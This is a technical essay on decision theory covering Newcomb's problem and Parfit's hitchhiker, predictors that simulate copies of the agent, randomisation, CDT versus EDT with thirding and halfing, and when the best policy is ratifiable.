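An agent can know that the predictor is 80% accurate without knowing how its errors arise. In 2006 Neal suggested that the predictor might always run an accurate simulation, but have a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box incorrectly. Suppose the assistant ignores the forecast 40% of the time and tosses a coin instead. The contents of the box are still correct 80% of the time, and with M = 2,000 and K = 1,000 one-boxing still earns 1,600 on average and two-boxing 1,400. But there is now always a copy, so halfers and thirders both give a credence of 1/2 to being it. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.6, which is worth 1,200. If the agent is real, one-boxing loses 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 100 on average, so the halfer who took both boxes before now takes one.

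The noise could also be in the real agent. Cooper and colleagues discuss an example in which medication sometimes makes a person choose at random. Suppose the predictor always runs a clear-headed copy and follows its choice, but the real agent then takes medication that makes it choose at random 40% of the time. The forecast still matches the real agent's act 80% of the time. An agent who means to take one box now always has a full opaque box and sometimes takes the clear one too by accident, so it earns 2,200 on average. One who means to take both earns 800 on average. A confused agent isn't deliberating, so an agent who is deliberating has more reason to think it is the copy.

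| Source of the errors (r = 0.8, M = 2,000, K = 1,000) | Average for one-boxing and two-boxing | Credence in being the copy: thirding, halfing | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT: thirding, halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor guesses 40% of the time and runs no copy | 1,600 and 1,400 | 0.375, 0.3 | 125, −100 |
| Predictor always runs a copy, but an assistant tosses a coin 40% of the time | 1,600 and 1,400 | 0.5, 0.5 | 100, 100 |
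| Predictor always follows the copy, but the real agent chooses at random 40% of the time | 2,200 and 800 | 0.625, 0.7 | 875, 1,100 |

The first two rows count against combining halfing with CDT. The two predictors fill the box equally often for any given policy, and differ only in whether they run a copy whose choice they will ignore. That difference shouldn't affect whether to take one box. A thirder's credence in being a copy also changes, but the thirder's choice doesn't, because the higher credence exactly offsets the smaller effect of each copy's choice. Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this. Many credences in being a copy fit the rule connecting the agent's policy to the predictor's behaviour, each with its own account of how much a copy's choice matters, and all of them lead a follower of CDT to accept the same policies.

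If the predictor runs no copy of the agent, for instance because it relies on population statistics, a follower of CDT has zero credence that they are a copy and takes both boxes.

A predictor's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the copy's choice matters. Neal considers a predictor that always follows the copy's choice, where the copy matches the real agent only with probability r. With the usual amounts, EDT favours one-boxing by 999,000r. At r = 0.5 this is 499,500, the same advantage that CDT gives at any accuracy. The copy still decides whether the box is full, even though its choice predicts the real agent's no better than chance. If the predictor tossed a coin instead, the agent would have no reason to take one box. However, Neal doubts that a simulation this poor could feel like the real thing, and an agent who could tell the difference would know whether it was the copy.

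The predictor may also err more often for some agents than for others. Neal imagines that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee individual random draws, is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the predictor has predicted one box, so the prediction is right if the draw selects one box and wrong if it selects two. The 80% figure therefore applies only until the participant knows the result of the draw.

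Faults in the simulation raise a similar problem. If the simulation tends to fail for people who think of a particular argument, a participant who has just thought of it should not rely on the predictor's overall record. A careless assistant's mistakes don't raise this problem, because they are unrelated to how participants think and so give nobody reason to feel especially unpredictable.

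## What changes when the agent can toss a coin?

So far, the copy and the real agent have each tossed their own coin, and the predictor has acted on the copy's result. A predictor might instead foresee how the real agent's coin will land, or know only how the coin is weighted. An agent with a coin can earn two and a half times as much from one of these predictors as from another, while an agent without a coin earns the same from all of them, because its probability of paying, or of taking one box, is always 0 or 1.

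### Five predictors

The table compares five predictors, each always right about what it can foresee. Newcomb's problem has the usual amounts, and the hitchhiker has the absent-minded driver's payoffs: 4 for a free ride, 1 for being rescued and paying, and 0 for being left in the desert. As before, q is the probability of taking one box and p is the probability of paying.

| What the predictor does | Newcomb's problem: best q (average payoff) | Hitchhiker: best p (average payoff) |
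|---|---|---|
| Foresees the toss and acts on the result | 1 (1,000,000) | 1 (1) |
| Runs one copy, which makes its own toss | 1 (1,000,000) | 0.67 (1.33) |
| Reads the coin's bias, and fills the box or gives a lift if q or p is at least 1/2 | 0.5 (1,000,500) | 0.5 (2.5) |
| Runs three copies and follows the majority | 0.9998 (1,000,000.08) | 0.70 (1.49) |
| Never fills the box or gives a lift if the agent randomises | 1 (1,000,000) | 1 (1) |

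Let f be the probability that the predictor fills the box or gives the lift. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the one box with probability q has an expected payoff of 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − q). A hitchhiker who pays with probability p can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p once he reaches town. If the rescuer can't foresee the toss, the hitchhiker's overall expected payoff is therefore f(4 − 3p). If the rescuer can foresee it, the hitchhiker reaches town only when the coin tells him to pay, so he gets 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing.

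If the rescuer runs one copy, f = p, which gives the familiar 4p − 3p². If she reads the bias, f = 1 whenever p is at least 1/2. The hitchhiker then does best with p = 1/2, the lowest value that still gets him a lift, and averages 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If she follows the majority of three copies, f is 3p² − 2p³, the probability that at least two of them pay. His expected payoff, (3p² − 2p³)(4 − 3p), has slope 3p(8 − 17p + 8p²) and is highest at p = (17 − √33)/16, or about 0.70.

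With more copies, the rescuer can estimate the coin's bias more accurately. With five copies, the hitchhiker should still pay about 70% of the time, but his average payoff is now 1.59. With 101 copies, he should pay about 60% of the time, for an average of about 2.2. He can refuse more often without losing the lift because, with more copies, an unlucky draw is less likely to leave a hitchhiker who usually pays stranded in the desert.

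### One toss or two

If the rescuer foresees the toss, a single random result determines both her forecast and the hitchhiker's action. He therefore has only a mixed strategy in the strict sense, and Piccione and Rubinstein showed that such a strategy can't beat the best fixed plan. If the copy instead tosses its own coin, he has a behavioural strategy.

There are cases in between. Suppose the rescuer's simulation reproduces the toss with probability t, and otherwise the copy's coin lands independently. The hitchhiker's average payoff is

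tp + (1 − t)(4p − 3p²) = (4 − 3t)p − 3(1 − t)p².

At t = 1/3 he should pay with probability 3/4, which earns 1.125. Once t reaches 2/3 he should always pay, so randomising can be pointless for this hitchhiker even if the rescuer doesn't foresee every toss.

In Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs from the two choices add, the two predictors give the same average, 1,000 + 999,000q, but the possible outcomes differ. An agent who tosses a fair coin averages 500,500 with either predictor. If the predictor foresees the toss, the agent always gets either a million or a thousand. If the copy tosses its own coin, a quarter of such agents get nothing and another quarter get 1,001,000. Someone who cared about risk as well as the average could therefore prefer one predictor to the other.

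### A predictor that knows only the odds

In his 2005 post, Aaronson anticipated that an agent might try to outwit the predictor by letting a coin decide. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box with probability q, it can fill the box with probability q. The average payoff is then again 1,000 + 999,000q, so the agent does best by taking one box for certain. One reader objected that nobody could foresee the coin with complete accuracy. Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs to know the agent's probabilities. He gave a similar answer to a reader who thought quantum randomness would make his own exact copy choose differently.

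This rule, which Aaronson repeated in a 2013 book, has the same effect on the agent's winnings as running one copy. Aryal and colleagues also use it. Their perfect predictor reads the agent's policy and forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. Neal points out that EDT and CDT still disagree under the matching rule, with EDT recommending q = 1 and CDT recommending q = 0. The CDT recommendation assumes that the agent is sure it is not a copy. This is natural if the predictor only calculates a probability, though Aaronson would count a good enough calculation as another instance of the agent.

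A predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the toss is right more often if it always forecasts the more likely act than if it follows the matching rule. If q is 0.6, always forecasting one-boxing is right 60% of the time. Forecasting one-boxing with probability 0.6 is right only when the forecast and the act are both one-boxing or both two-boxing, which happens 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. The predictor that always forecasts the more likely act is the one that reads the bias, and it is also the one a randomising agent can exploit most. Against it, an agent with a fair coin gets the million every time and the extra thousand half the time.

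This works only if the agent follows the result of the coin toss. Once he knows that his coin's bias is enough to fill the box, he would gain 1,000 by taking both boxes even when the result is to take one. If he would therefore ignore the result, his real probability of taking one box is 0, and a predictor that reads him correctly leaves the box empty. If the predictor required q to be strictly greater than 1/2, the agent could get as close to 1,000,500 as he liked but never reach it, so there would be no best policy. The sudden jump at the cut-off also makes it hard to represent the predictor by a fixed number of copies.

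A cut-off of 1/2 suits a predictor whose only aim is to be right. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that a rescuer with money at stake would choose a different one. In its example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it cheats, Bob keeps her $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot first, but she learns only how likely it is to cooperate, whereas in the earlier work on Alice and Bobble she learned what the system would actually do.

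Suppose Bob considers sending a robot that always cooperates. One that cooperates 99% of the time would be better for him, and Alice would still trust it after inspecting it, because her expected gain would still be positive. The same reasoning leads him to lower the probability to 100/120, or about 83%, where she gains nothing on average from trusting the robot. But she paid $2,000 to inspect it, and to recover that she would need a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time. She therefore has no reason to inspect, Bob has no reason to send an honest robot, and in the only equilibrium she keeps her money. If Alice can foresee the action itself, there is an equilibrium in which both of them do better.

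Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities never helps in games where the simulated agent sees the other player's move before acting. Parfit's Hitchhiker is such a game, because the hitchhiker already knows he has had his lift when he decides whether to pay. The average of 2.5 in the table therefore requires a rescuer who follows her rule regardless of her own payoff. A rescuer who cared about the fare, and had to pay to learn how likely the hitchhiker is to pay, might choose not to find out.

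Alice does better if she can also choose to trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing which option she chose. In the example, partial trust gains her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it cheats. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. This gives him a reason to keep the rate at about 88%. At that rate, full trust still earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which is more than an inspection costs. If inspections cost little enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit, although Bob occasionally sends a robot that always cheats.

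### Why several copies make a little randomness worthwhile

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might well run more than one. Neal suggests that if it can't measure the agent's brain exactly, it could vary the runs randomly to reflect its uncertainty, and the majority result would then be a better guide than any single run. He analyses a case with three simulations that differ only because the agent deliberately randomises.

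Suppose an agent who always takes one box starts taking both with some tiny probability e. This earns an extra 1,000e on average. The agent loses the million only if at least two of the three copies also take both, which has a probability of about 3e². If e is small enough, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the change is worthwhile. The best value of e is about 1/6,000, which gives the q of 0.9998 in the table and earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box.

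The agent would reach the same answer by reasoning from the inside. Four indistinguishable agents face the choice, so the agent should have credence 3/4 that it is a copy and 1/4 that it is real. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2q(1 − q). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2q(1 − q) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000,

which is zero at the same q. CDT and EDT agree here, because the agent already knows the bias that all four use, and the result of its own toss tells it nothing more about the others. An agent who drifted slightly above or below this q would also have a reason to move back. Always taking both boxes is stable too, though it earns only 1,000.

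Neal thinks the eight cents matter because they count against the idea that a person and their simulations are one person, who must always choose alike. If that were right, randomising could never help. The example shows that the value of a policy can depend on the copies acting differently. But a defender of the idea could reply that the copies still share a policy, and that choosing the policy is the decision that matters.

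At the usual fare, the hitchhiker is in the same position. He should always pay if there is one copy, but with three he should refuse about once in 6,000 times, because a single copy's refusal no longer leaves him to die. He too gains about eight cents by sometimes refusing.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives a general condition for when randomising is best in Newcomb's problem, assuming that the predictor's response depends only on how likely the agent is to take both boxes. In the notation used here, when randomising is best, the best q is a point between 0 and 1 where the slope of f equals the small prize divided by the large one, which is 1/1,000 with the usual amounts. If the slope is always greater, the agent should take one box for certain, and if it is always smaller, the agent should take both. A predictor that runs one copy has f = q, with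 a slope of 1, so randomising doesn't help. With three copies, the slope is 6q(1 − q), which falls to 0 as q approaches 1.

A policy can meet this condition without being the best one. With three copies, the slope equals 1/1,000 at two values of q, about 0.9998 and about 0.0002. The smaller value is the worst policy, with an average slightly below the 1,000 from always taking both boxes. The condition also doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the bias, because f then jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope at the jump.

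### Can a deterministic agent randomise?

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs, so a copy that receives identical inputs must act as the real agent does. Suppose two copies in identical rooms each choose left or right, and win only if they choose differently. Deterministic copies always lose, but copies with their own fair coins can win half the time. For the same reason, a deterministic hitchhiker whose copy sees exactly what he sees can't earn more than 1 with the absent-minded driver's payoffs.

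A random number generator in the agent's program doesn't change this. It calculates its output from a starting number, so a rescuer who copies the program and that number will get the same "random" choice. Neal gives a human example, in which someone decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. The choice feels random to them because they don't know the answer until they work it out. But a simulation of their thoughts would do the same sum, so against this predictor they have effectively drawn a plan in advance.

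A deterministic agent needs something in its surroundings that differs between the two occasions without revealing which is which. The hitchhiker could resolve to pay only if the second hand of the clock in town is past the 20-second mark. If the simulated clock and the real clock show unrelated times, he pays with probability 2/3 on each occasion, independently, and averages 4/3. If the rescuer can work out when he will arrive and sets the simulated clock to match, he averages only 2/3 and would do better by always paying. So whether he can make independent draws depends on what the rescuer reproduces in the simulation, as well as on how he is built.

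Needing a coin is unlikely to be a real limitation for most artificial agents. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) says that the assumption of independent randomisation is arguably almost always satisfied for such agents in practice. It adds that an agent could conceivably lack this ability, and that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems it covers. Lacking a coin matters little in Newcomb's problem, since the best plan without one is at most $500 short of the best plan with one. It matters more for the absent-minded driver, who loses a quarter of his best average payoff without a coin and has no ratifiable policy under CDT.

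### Accuracy and indecision

Unforeseeable coin tosses also cause trouble for the usual statement of Newcomb's problem. Neal requires that nothing the participant knows should change how likely the prediction is to be right, given that they take one box or given that they take both. Most writers leave this condition implicit, but the standard argument for EDT relies on it to multiply the million by the predictor's accuracy.

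Neal's participants who take one box with probability 0.8 violate this condition, because they know that the predictor has forecast one box. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, that the overall chance of a correct prediction is the same whatever the participant knows, including the bias they have chosen. The weaker condition does not support the standard argument for EDT, because someone with a bias of 0.8 already knows that the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes would give them no evidence that it is empty.

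Neal argues that some participants will end up randomising even if they never decide to. His example is the Newcomb insurance problem, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed described in 2014. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, depending on the prediction, and the clear box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before opening them, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

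| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is right 80% of the time, EDT recommends taking one box and betting "right", which is worth 0.8 × 125 − 0.2 × 75 = 85. But in both columns this plan earns 50 less than taking both boxes and betting "wrong". Taking both boxes and betting "right" likewise earns 50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". A follower of CDT who compares complete plans will therefore consider only the two that end with a bet on "wrong".

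The agent can't settle on either plan. If x is his probability that the predictor foresaw him taking one box, taking both and betting "wrong" is worth 200x − 25, while taking one and betting "wrong" is always worth 75. As he leans towards taking one box, x rises towards 0.8, where taking both is worth 135, so he switches to both. As he leans towards both, x falls towards 0.2, where taking both is worth only 15, so he switches back to one. When the time comes to bet, he will abandon whichever plan he chose, because the predictor is right more than 75% of the time and he will want to bet "right".

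Neal imagines that the participant has a button that switches his choice between one box and both, and that his choice becomes final at a moment he can't foresee. Each time he reconsiders, he may have a reason to press the button. He ends up switching back and forth, with each option selected about half the time, so his final choice is effectively a fair coin toss, even though he didn't intend to randomise. If the predictor can't foresee the result, it will be right about him only half the time, rather than the 80% of the time that the problem assumes. Neal concludes that no ordinary method of prediction could produce this problem for people who reason in this way. A predictor might still be right 80% of the time about participants in general, but a test of CDT requires that accuracy for followers of CDT.

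If the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, EDT's recommendation is stable for a follower of CDT too, because he might be the simulated copy. Suppose he expects his counterpart to follow that recommendation, taking one box and betting "right", and considers taking both and betting "wrong" instead. If he is real, he gets 175. If he is the copy, his choice makes the predictor leave the real box empty, and the real participant loses 75. The average is 50, compared with 125 if he follows the recommendation.

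Other plans can be stable. If the clear box holds $40, one such plan, worth 99.50, is to randomise between the two plans that bet "wrong". Neal recommends the stable plan with the highest value, which is still to take one box and bet "right". But he doubts that any simulation could follow a participant who was really wavering, because the smallest inaccuracy might change the decision.

### Is it fair to punish randomising?

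Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who consciously randomises, whether by tossing a coin or by basing the choice on whether the next object they see is blue. Neal calls the rule "an unmotivated restriction" and compares it to leaving the box empty if the participant uses logarithms while deliberating.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Nozick, because an unforeseeable coin limits how accurate any predictor can be, while using logarithms doesn't make someone harder to predict. Nozick's problem depends on the agent believing that the predictor is almost certainly right, and the rule keeps that belief reasonable by discouraging coins. But the rule is heavy-handed. If the aim is only to stop the agent from profiting by a coin, the predictor need only foresee the toss, run one copy or match the agent's probabilities. An agent facing any of these predictors does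 best to take one box for certain, and the predictor can ignore how the agent reached its decision.

The rule also makes the payoff depend on more than the policy. Suppose one person deliberately gives himself a one-in-a-million chance of taking both boxes, while another means to take one but has the same chance of grabbing both by accident. They have the same q, but Nozick's predictor punishes only the first. If it punished both, hardly anyone would get the million, since everyone has some chance of such an accident. The predictor therefore has to know both how uncertain the agent's behaviour is and why. This violates Sjölander's assumption that agents with the same probabilities get the same response.

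In Newcomb's problem these objections matter little in practice. Without the rule, a coin could gain the agent at most $500 on top of the million, which doesn't affect the argument between one-boxers and two-boxers. A writer discussing that argument can reasonably exclude coins for simplicity.

Excluding coins has a larger effect in the hitchhiker's problem. With the driver's payoffs, it lowers the hitchhiker's best average from 1.33 to 1 if the rescuer runs one copy, and from 2.5 to 1 if she reads the bias. A writer can stipulate that Newcomb's predictor punishes randomisers, because it has no interests of its own, but it is harder to see why a rescuer would do so. Once Alice has inspected a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, refusing to deal with it would cost her an expected $18,800. She would like Bob to believe that she will refuse, but he has no reason to believe it unless she can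 bind herself in advance.

The restriction is most questionable in problems designed to show that CDT gives unstable advice. Neal quotes a 2019 paper by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who assume that their agent either can't randomise or would be severely punished for it. Some agents really can't randomise, so the case is worth studying. But for many followers of CDT, tossing a coin is the natural way out of the instability, and an objection that assumes the agent has no coin applies only to agents without one. If Neal is right that wavering can amount to randomising, the punishment is also a problem, because the predictor would be punishing the agent for following the theory that the problem is supposed to test.

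## Can every prediction problem be rewritten with copies of the agent?

Two of the five predictors compared above run copies of the agent, so a game tree with extra decision points describes them exactly. Other predictors read the bias of the agent's coin or foresee how it lands, and a predictor might also be a twin who tends to think like the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether problems like these have equivalents in which copies of the agent make the prediction. If they do, a follower of CDT who might be one of the copies can accept the best plan, as in Newcomb's problem. The answer depends mostly on the curve that shows how the predictor's behaviour varies with the agent's policy.

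### Dependants and dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a "dependant". Suppose the agent can either cooperate or defect, and cooperates with probability p. A dependence function F then gives the dependant's probability of cooperating, F(p). Each decision point belongs to one dependant, which makes a fresh random draw from its policy whenever a run reaches that point. The action drawn leads to another decision point or to a final payoff.

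The agent making the real choice is also a dependant, normally with F(p) = p, which makes it an exact copy. For the predictor that sometimes runs a copy and otherwise tosses a coin, F is a straight line. F describes only how the agent expects the dependant to behave given each policy the agent might have, so it need not come from simulation.

The main example in the paper is about identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against her sister, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, and the police wake her twice to ask. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. So cooperating always costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is always worth 3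 to her. If Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) at each awakening, Dorothea's expected payoff is

U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. In the first version of the example,

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Both policies earn her 25/12, or about 2.08. Her best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which earns about 2.19.

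### Copies that match exactly

Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who runs three copies of Dorothea at each awakening. Theodora does what the majority of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

(5/6)(3p² − 2p³) + (1/6)(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

which is F(p). The two awakenings involve six copies, and there is one real Dorothea, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is a copy.

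A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea gains 3 from this only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). Multiplying these together, a copy that cooperates gains 4p(1 − p)F(p) on average, while the real Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating. The overall advantage of cooperating is therefore

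(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This is one seventh of the slope of U, so it is zero at the best plan. If Dorothea follows CDT and expects to cooperate with probability 0.88, she has no reason to change that policy, though some worse policies are also ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues prove that N copies can reproduce a dependence function exactly if and only if it is a polynomial of degree N or less that one can write without negative coefficients. Theodora's F seems to fail because of the term −(4/3)p³. But the polynomial may use both p and 1 − p, and multiplying the shorter terms by p + (1 − p), which equals 1, gives

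F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

Each term corresponds to a number of copies that cooperate. For example, exactly two of the three cooperate with probability 3p²(1 − p), and Theodora then cooperates with probability 5/6, so the coefficient of p²(1 − p) is 3 × 5/6 = 5/2. A negative coefficient would require a negative probability. The probability of defecting, 1 − F(p), must also have no negative coefficients when written in the same terms, because otherwise Theodora would sometimes have to cooperate with a probability above 1.

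The function 4p(1 − p) cannot be rewritten with copies. It describes a dependant that always cooperates with an agent that tosses a fair coin and never cooperates with an agent that has made up its mind. If p = 0, all N copies defect, so the dependant must defect whenever it sees N defections. But if p = 1/2, all N copies still defect with probability 1/2^N, so the dependant would sometimes defect when the function requires it to always cooperate. Functions slightly below this one can be rewritten, but they need many copies: 3.9p(1 − p) needs at least 39, and 3.99p(1 − p) at least 399. In general, with two actions, a polynomial can be rewritten with copies if it is constant or if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

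A predictor with the agent's source code could calculate the agent's probabilities directly, so it might not need to count copies' actions. Cooper and colleagues show that we can't handle this case by treating a simulated agent's choice as a whole policy and applying F to that policy. In their example, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. The predictor runs four copies. If all four take the same box, it puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, it puts $3 in a random box. Otherwise, it leaves both empty.

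The agent's best plan is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time and to choose one particular box on 79% of those occasions, which earns roughly a cent. Suppose an agent following this plan believes that, if it is simulated, its choice counts as a whole policy. Choosing the box it buys less often for certain would then make the predictor put the money in the box the real agent buys more often. If the agent is real, the box it buys less often is also the better buy, because it is more likely to hold the money, so the agent would abandon the plan. If each copy's choice counts only as one action out of four, the best plan is ratifiable.

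### Using more and more copies

Even if no fixed number of copies matches a dependence function F exactly, a large number may come close. The dependant can run N copies and apply F to the share that cooperate. For F(p) = 4p(1 − p), this gives 3.6p(1 − p) with ten copies and 3.96p(1 − p) with a hundred. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any continuous F (one without jumps), the largest error shrinks to zero as N grows. The best plans of the approximate problems also approach those of the original. Since each approximate problem contains only copies, its best plan is ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

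The second version of the twin example needs this method or a similar one. Dorothea now takes medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both awakenings with the same probability, so F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1) for each awakening. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best plan is to cooperate for certain. No polynomial equals this square root, so exact simulation is impossible. But if N is large enough, using N copies at each awakening gives cooperating a positive advantage of roughly 0.8/(2N + 1).

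As the match improves, Dorothea becomes almost certain that she is a copy, and each copy's choice matters less and less. The method therefore gives her no definite credence for the original problem. Being a limit of ratifiable policies is also a weak reason to choose a policy. An approximation can stay very close to F and still have many small ripples, each with points where its slope is zero. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues give an example in which suitable ripples can make any policy a limit of ratifiable policies. But if the best plan is unique, it has the stronger property of being a limit of ratifiable policies whichever approximations one uses.

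### Matching the slope

To check whether a policy is ratifiable, an agent only needs to know what happens if it departs slightly from that policy. It can therefore use a model that gives the right value and slope of F at the policy it expects to follow, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

Suppose that Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain in the square-root case. There, F is 0.949 and its slope is 0.422. One copy per awakening is enough to match both. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the copy cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea's credence that she is a copy run by Theodora is then 2/3. Cooperating as a copy raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.422 × 0.949 = 0.4, which is worth 1.2. Cooperating as the real Dorothea costs 1.6 instead of 2, because the medication overrides a fifth of her choices. The overall advantage is

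(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 ≈ 0.27,

so cooperating for certain is ratifiable.

If Dorothea always defects, this model wrongly predicts that Theodora would cooperate with probability 0.527 at each awakening, when the true figure is 0.316. A follower of CDT can ignore the error, because she takes her policy as given and asks only what one act would change. The drawback is that the number and behaviour of the copies may now vary with what she expects to do. Cooper and colleagues treat this link as evidential, not causal, so departing from the policy on one occasion doesn't change which copies there are.

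The method works wherever F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box with probability 2q if q is below 1/2, and always fills it otherwise. The agent's best plan is q = 1/2, which earns 1,000,500 on average. But F has a corner there, with a slope of 2 on one side and 0 on the other, so the method has no single slope to match. Using more and more copies still works, because F has no jumps.

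### Weights instead of copies

Cooper and colleagues also describe a method that needs no copies. They call it "generalised generalised thirding", because "generalised thirding" already refers to ordinary thirding extended to any number of decision points. Each dependant has a weight, and the agent's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the dependant's weight multiplied by the expected number of visits to that point.

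The weight depends on how strongly the dependant responds to the agent's policy. Let "influence" mean how much the agent, if it were the dependant, would raise the dependant's probability of cooperating by choosing to cooperate instead of defect. The rule is

weight × influence = slope of F.

An exact copy has a slope of 1, so it can have a weight of 1 and an influence of 1, as in ordinary thirding. A dependant that ignores the agent has a slope of 0 and can have a weight of 0. The weight has a minimum because the dependant's probabilities after each choice must lie between 0 and 1 and must average out to F(p). Any larger weight is allowed if the influence is reduced to compensate.

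A dependant that runs N copies can have weight N, but the weight may be smaller than the number of copies needed. Take F(p) = 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), which equals 1/2 and has slope 2 at p = 1/2. A weight of 2 and an influence of 1 satisfy the rule. But an influence of 1 means that each choice settles what the dependant does, and two actual copies can't both do that, since they may disagree. If the number of copies is fixed, it takes at least seven to produce a slope this steep at p = 1/2. The minimum weight also helps to explain why 4p(1 − p) can't be simulated exactly. That minimum grows without limit as p approaches 1/2, and is already 102 at p = 0.49.

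In the square-root case, Cooper and colleagues give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora chooses twice, so her weight counts double, and Dorothea's credence that she is Theodora is 4/4.8 = 5/6. Cooperating then looks better by 1/6, down from 0.27 with one copy per awakening. Her credence rises from 2/3 to 5/6, but she still does best to cooperate.

### Why the best plan is always ratifiable

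The main theorem covers any problem with differentiable dependence functions. Under CDT with these weighted credences, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the agent's expected payoff has no upward slope in the direction of any action. The best policy is always ratifiable, because if the payoff sloped upward toward some action, a small shift toward that action would improve it. A policy where the slope is zero in every direction is also ratifiable, even if it is the worst one.

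The proof compares a small change of policy with a change to a single act. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to cooperate. Each dependant's behaviour changes by the size of that increase times the slope of its F. The chance that the increase alters two actions in the same run is proportional to its square, so one can ignore it if the increase is small enough. The effect on the expected payoff is then a sum over decision points. Each contributes the expected number of visits, times the slope of F, times the difference in payoff from acting differently there and nowhere else.

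Replacing each slope with weight × influence turns this sum into CDT's own calculation. Visits times weight gives the credence in being at that point, once divided by the total over all points. Influence times the difference in payoff is what the agent can expect to cause there. So

slope of U = (total of weight × expected visits) × (advantage of cooperating under CDT).

The total was 7 when Dorothea used three copies per awakening, so the advantage was one seventh of the slope. In the square-root case, the slope is 0.8 and the total is 4.8, so the advantage is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. If the total is positive, the advantage has the same sign as the slope of U. If the total is zero, no dependant responds to a small change and the agent is indifferent.

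The best plan can still be hard to find, as in other large problems with imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues show that even approximating it is hard. It is NP-complete to tell whether some plan reaches a target payoff or every plan falls short of it by a small fixed margin, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### Jumps and shared coins

The table shows which methods work for different dependence functions.

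| Dependant's probability of cooperating | Fixed number of copies | More and more copies | Matching the slope, or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (exact copy) | Yes, one | Yes | Yes |
| 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ | Yes, three | Yes | Yes |
| 4p(1 − p) | No | Yes | Yes |
| √(0.8p + 0.1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2p, up to a maximum of 1 | No | Yes | Not at p = 1/2 |
| 1 if p is at least 1/2, otherwise 0 | No | No | Not at p = 1/2 |

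The last row describes the predictor that reads the bias of the agent's coin. Nozick's rule against randomising produces a similar jump at q = 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can handle every problem with jumps. By "reasonable" they mean faithful and not fanciful. In a faithful theory, an agent always has some credence in being an exact copy of itself that might exist, and believes that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to choose it too. A fanciful theory sometimes assigns credence to decision points that have no chance of occurring.

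In their counterexample, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best plan is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow this plan knows that the wine is safe. If the agent is the one holding the bottle, drinking would gain 1. If it is the predictor, choosing to drink would poison the wine, but this would do no harm because nobody is going to drink it. A faithful theory requires some credence in being the one holding the bottle, so the agent wants to drink, and the best plan is not ratifiable.

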